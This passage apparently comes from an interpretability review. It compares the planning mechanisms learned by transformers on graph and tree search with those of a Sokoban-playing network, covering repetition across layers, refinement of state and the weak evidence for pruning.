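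Repetition carries over to transformers more readily. Brinkmann's network learned to climb one edge in each of several consecutive layers, although each layer has its own weights and had to learn the operation separately. Set merging also repeats from layer to layer. Networks can therefore learn a repeated rule without sharing weights, but sharing them, as looped transformers do, may make the rule easier to learn or to extend to longer problems.

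Gradual refinement is harder to compare because it can mean adding information or correcting it. Each transformer layer adds its result to the existing state, which makes it easy to build up a path or a set of reachable nodes in stages. The Sokoban network also corrects information when it replaces a plan with a better one. The transformers trained on trees and graphs did not need to make such corrections, because a node correctly marked as reachable stays reachable.

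The evidence is weakest for pruning. Merging sets resembles the flood that marks every reachable square, since dead ends remain in the sets without affecting the result. The network only has to choose a next node from which it can reach the goal, without comparing complete routes. Brinkmann's fallback comes closer to pruning because it avoids children that are dead ends, but it checks only one step ahead. The models that write out depth-first search go back from dead ends, but they learned this from written examples. A fairer test of whether transformers learn to abandon a failed plan would be a task like Sokoban, where one box's route can block another and merging reachable squares is not enough.
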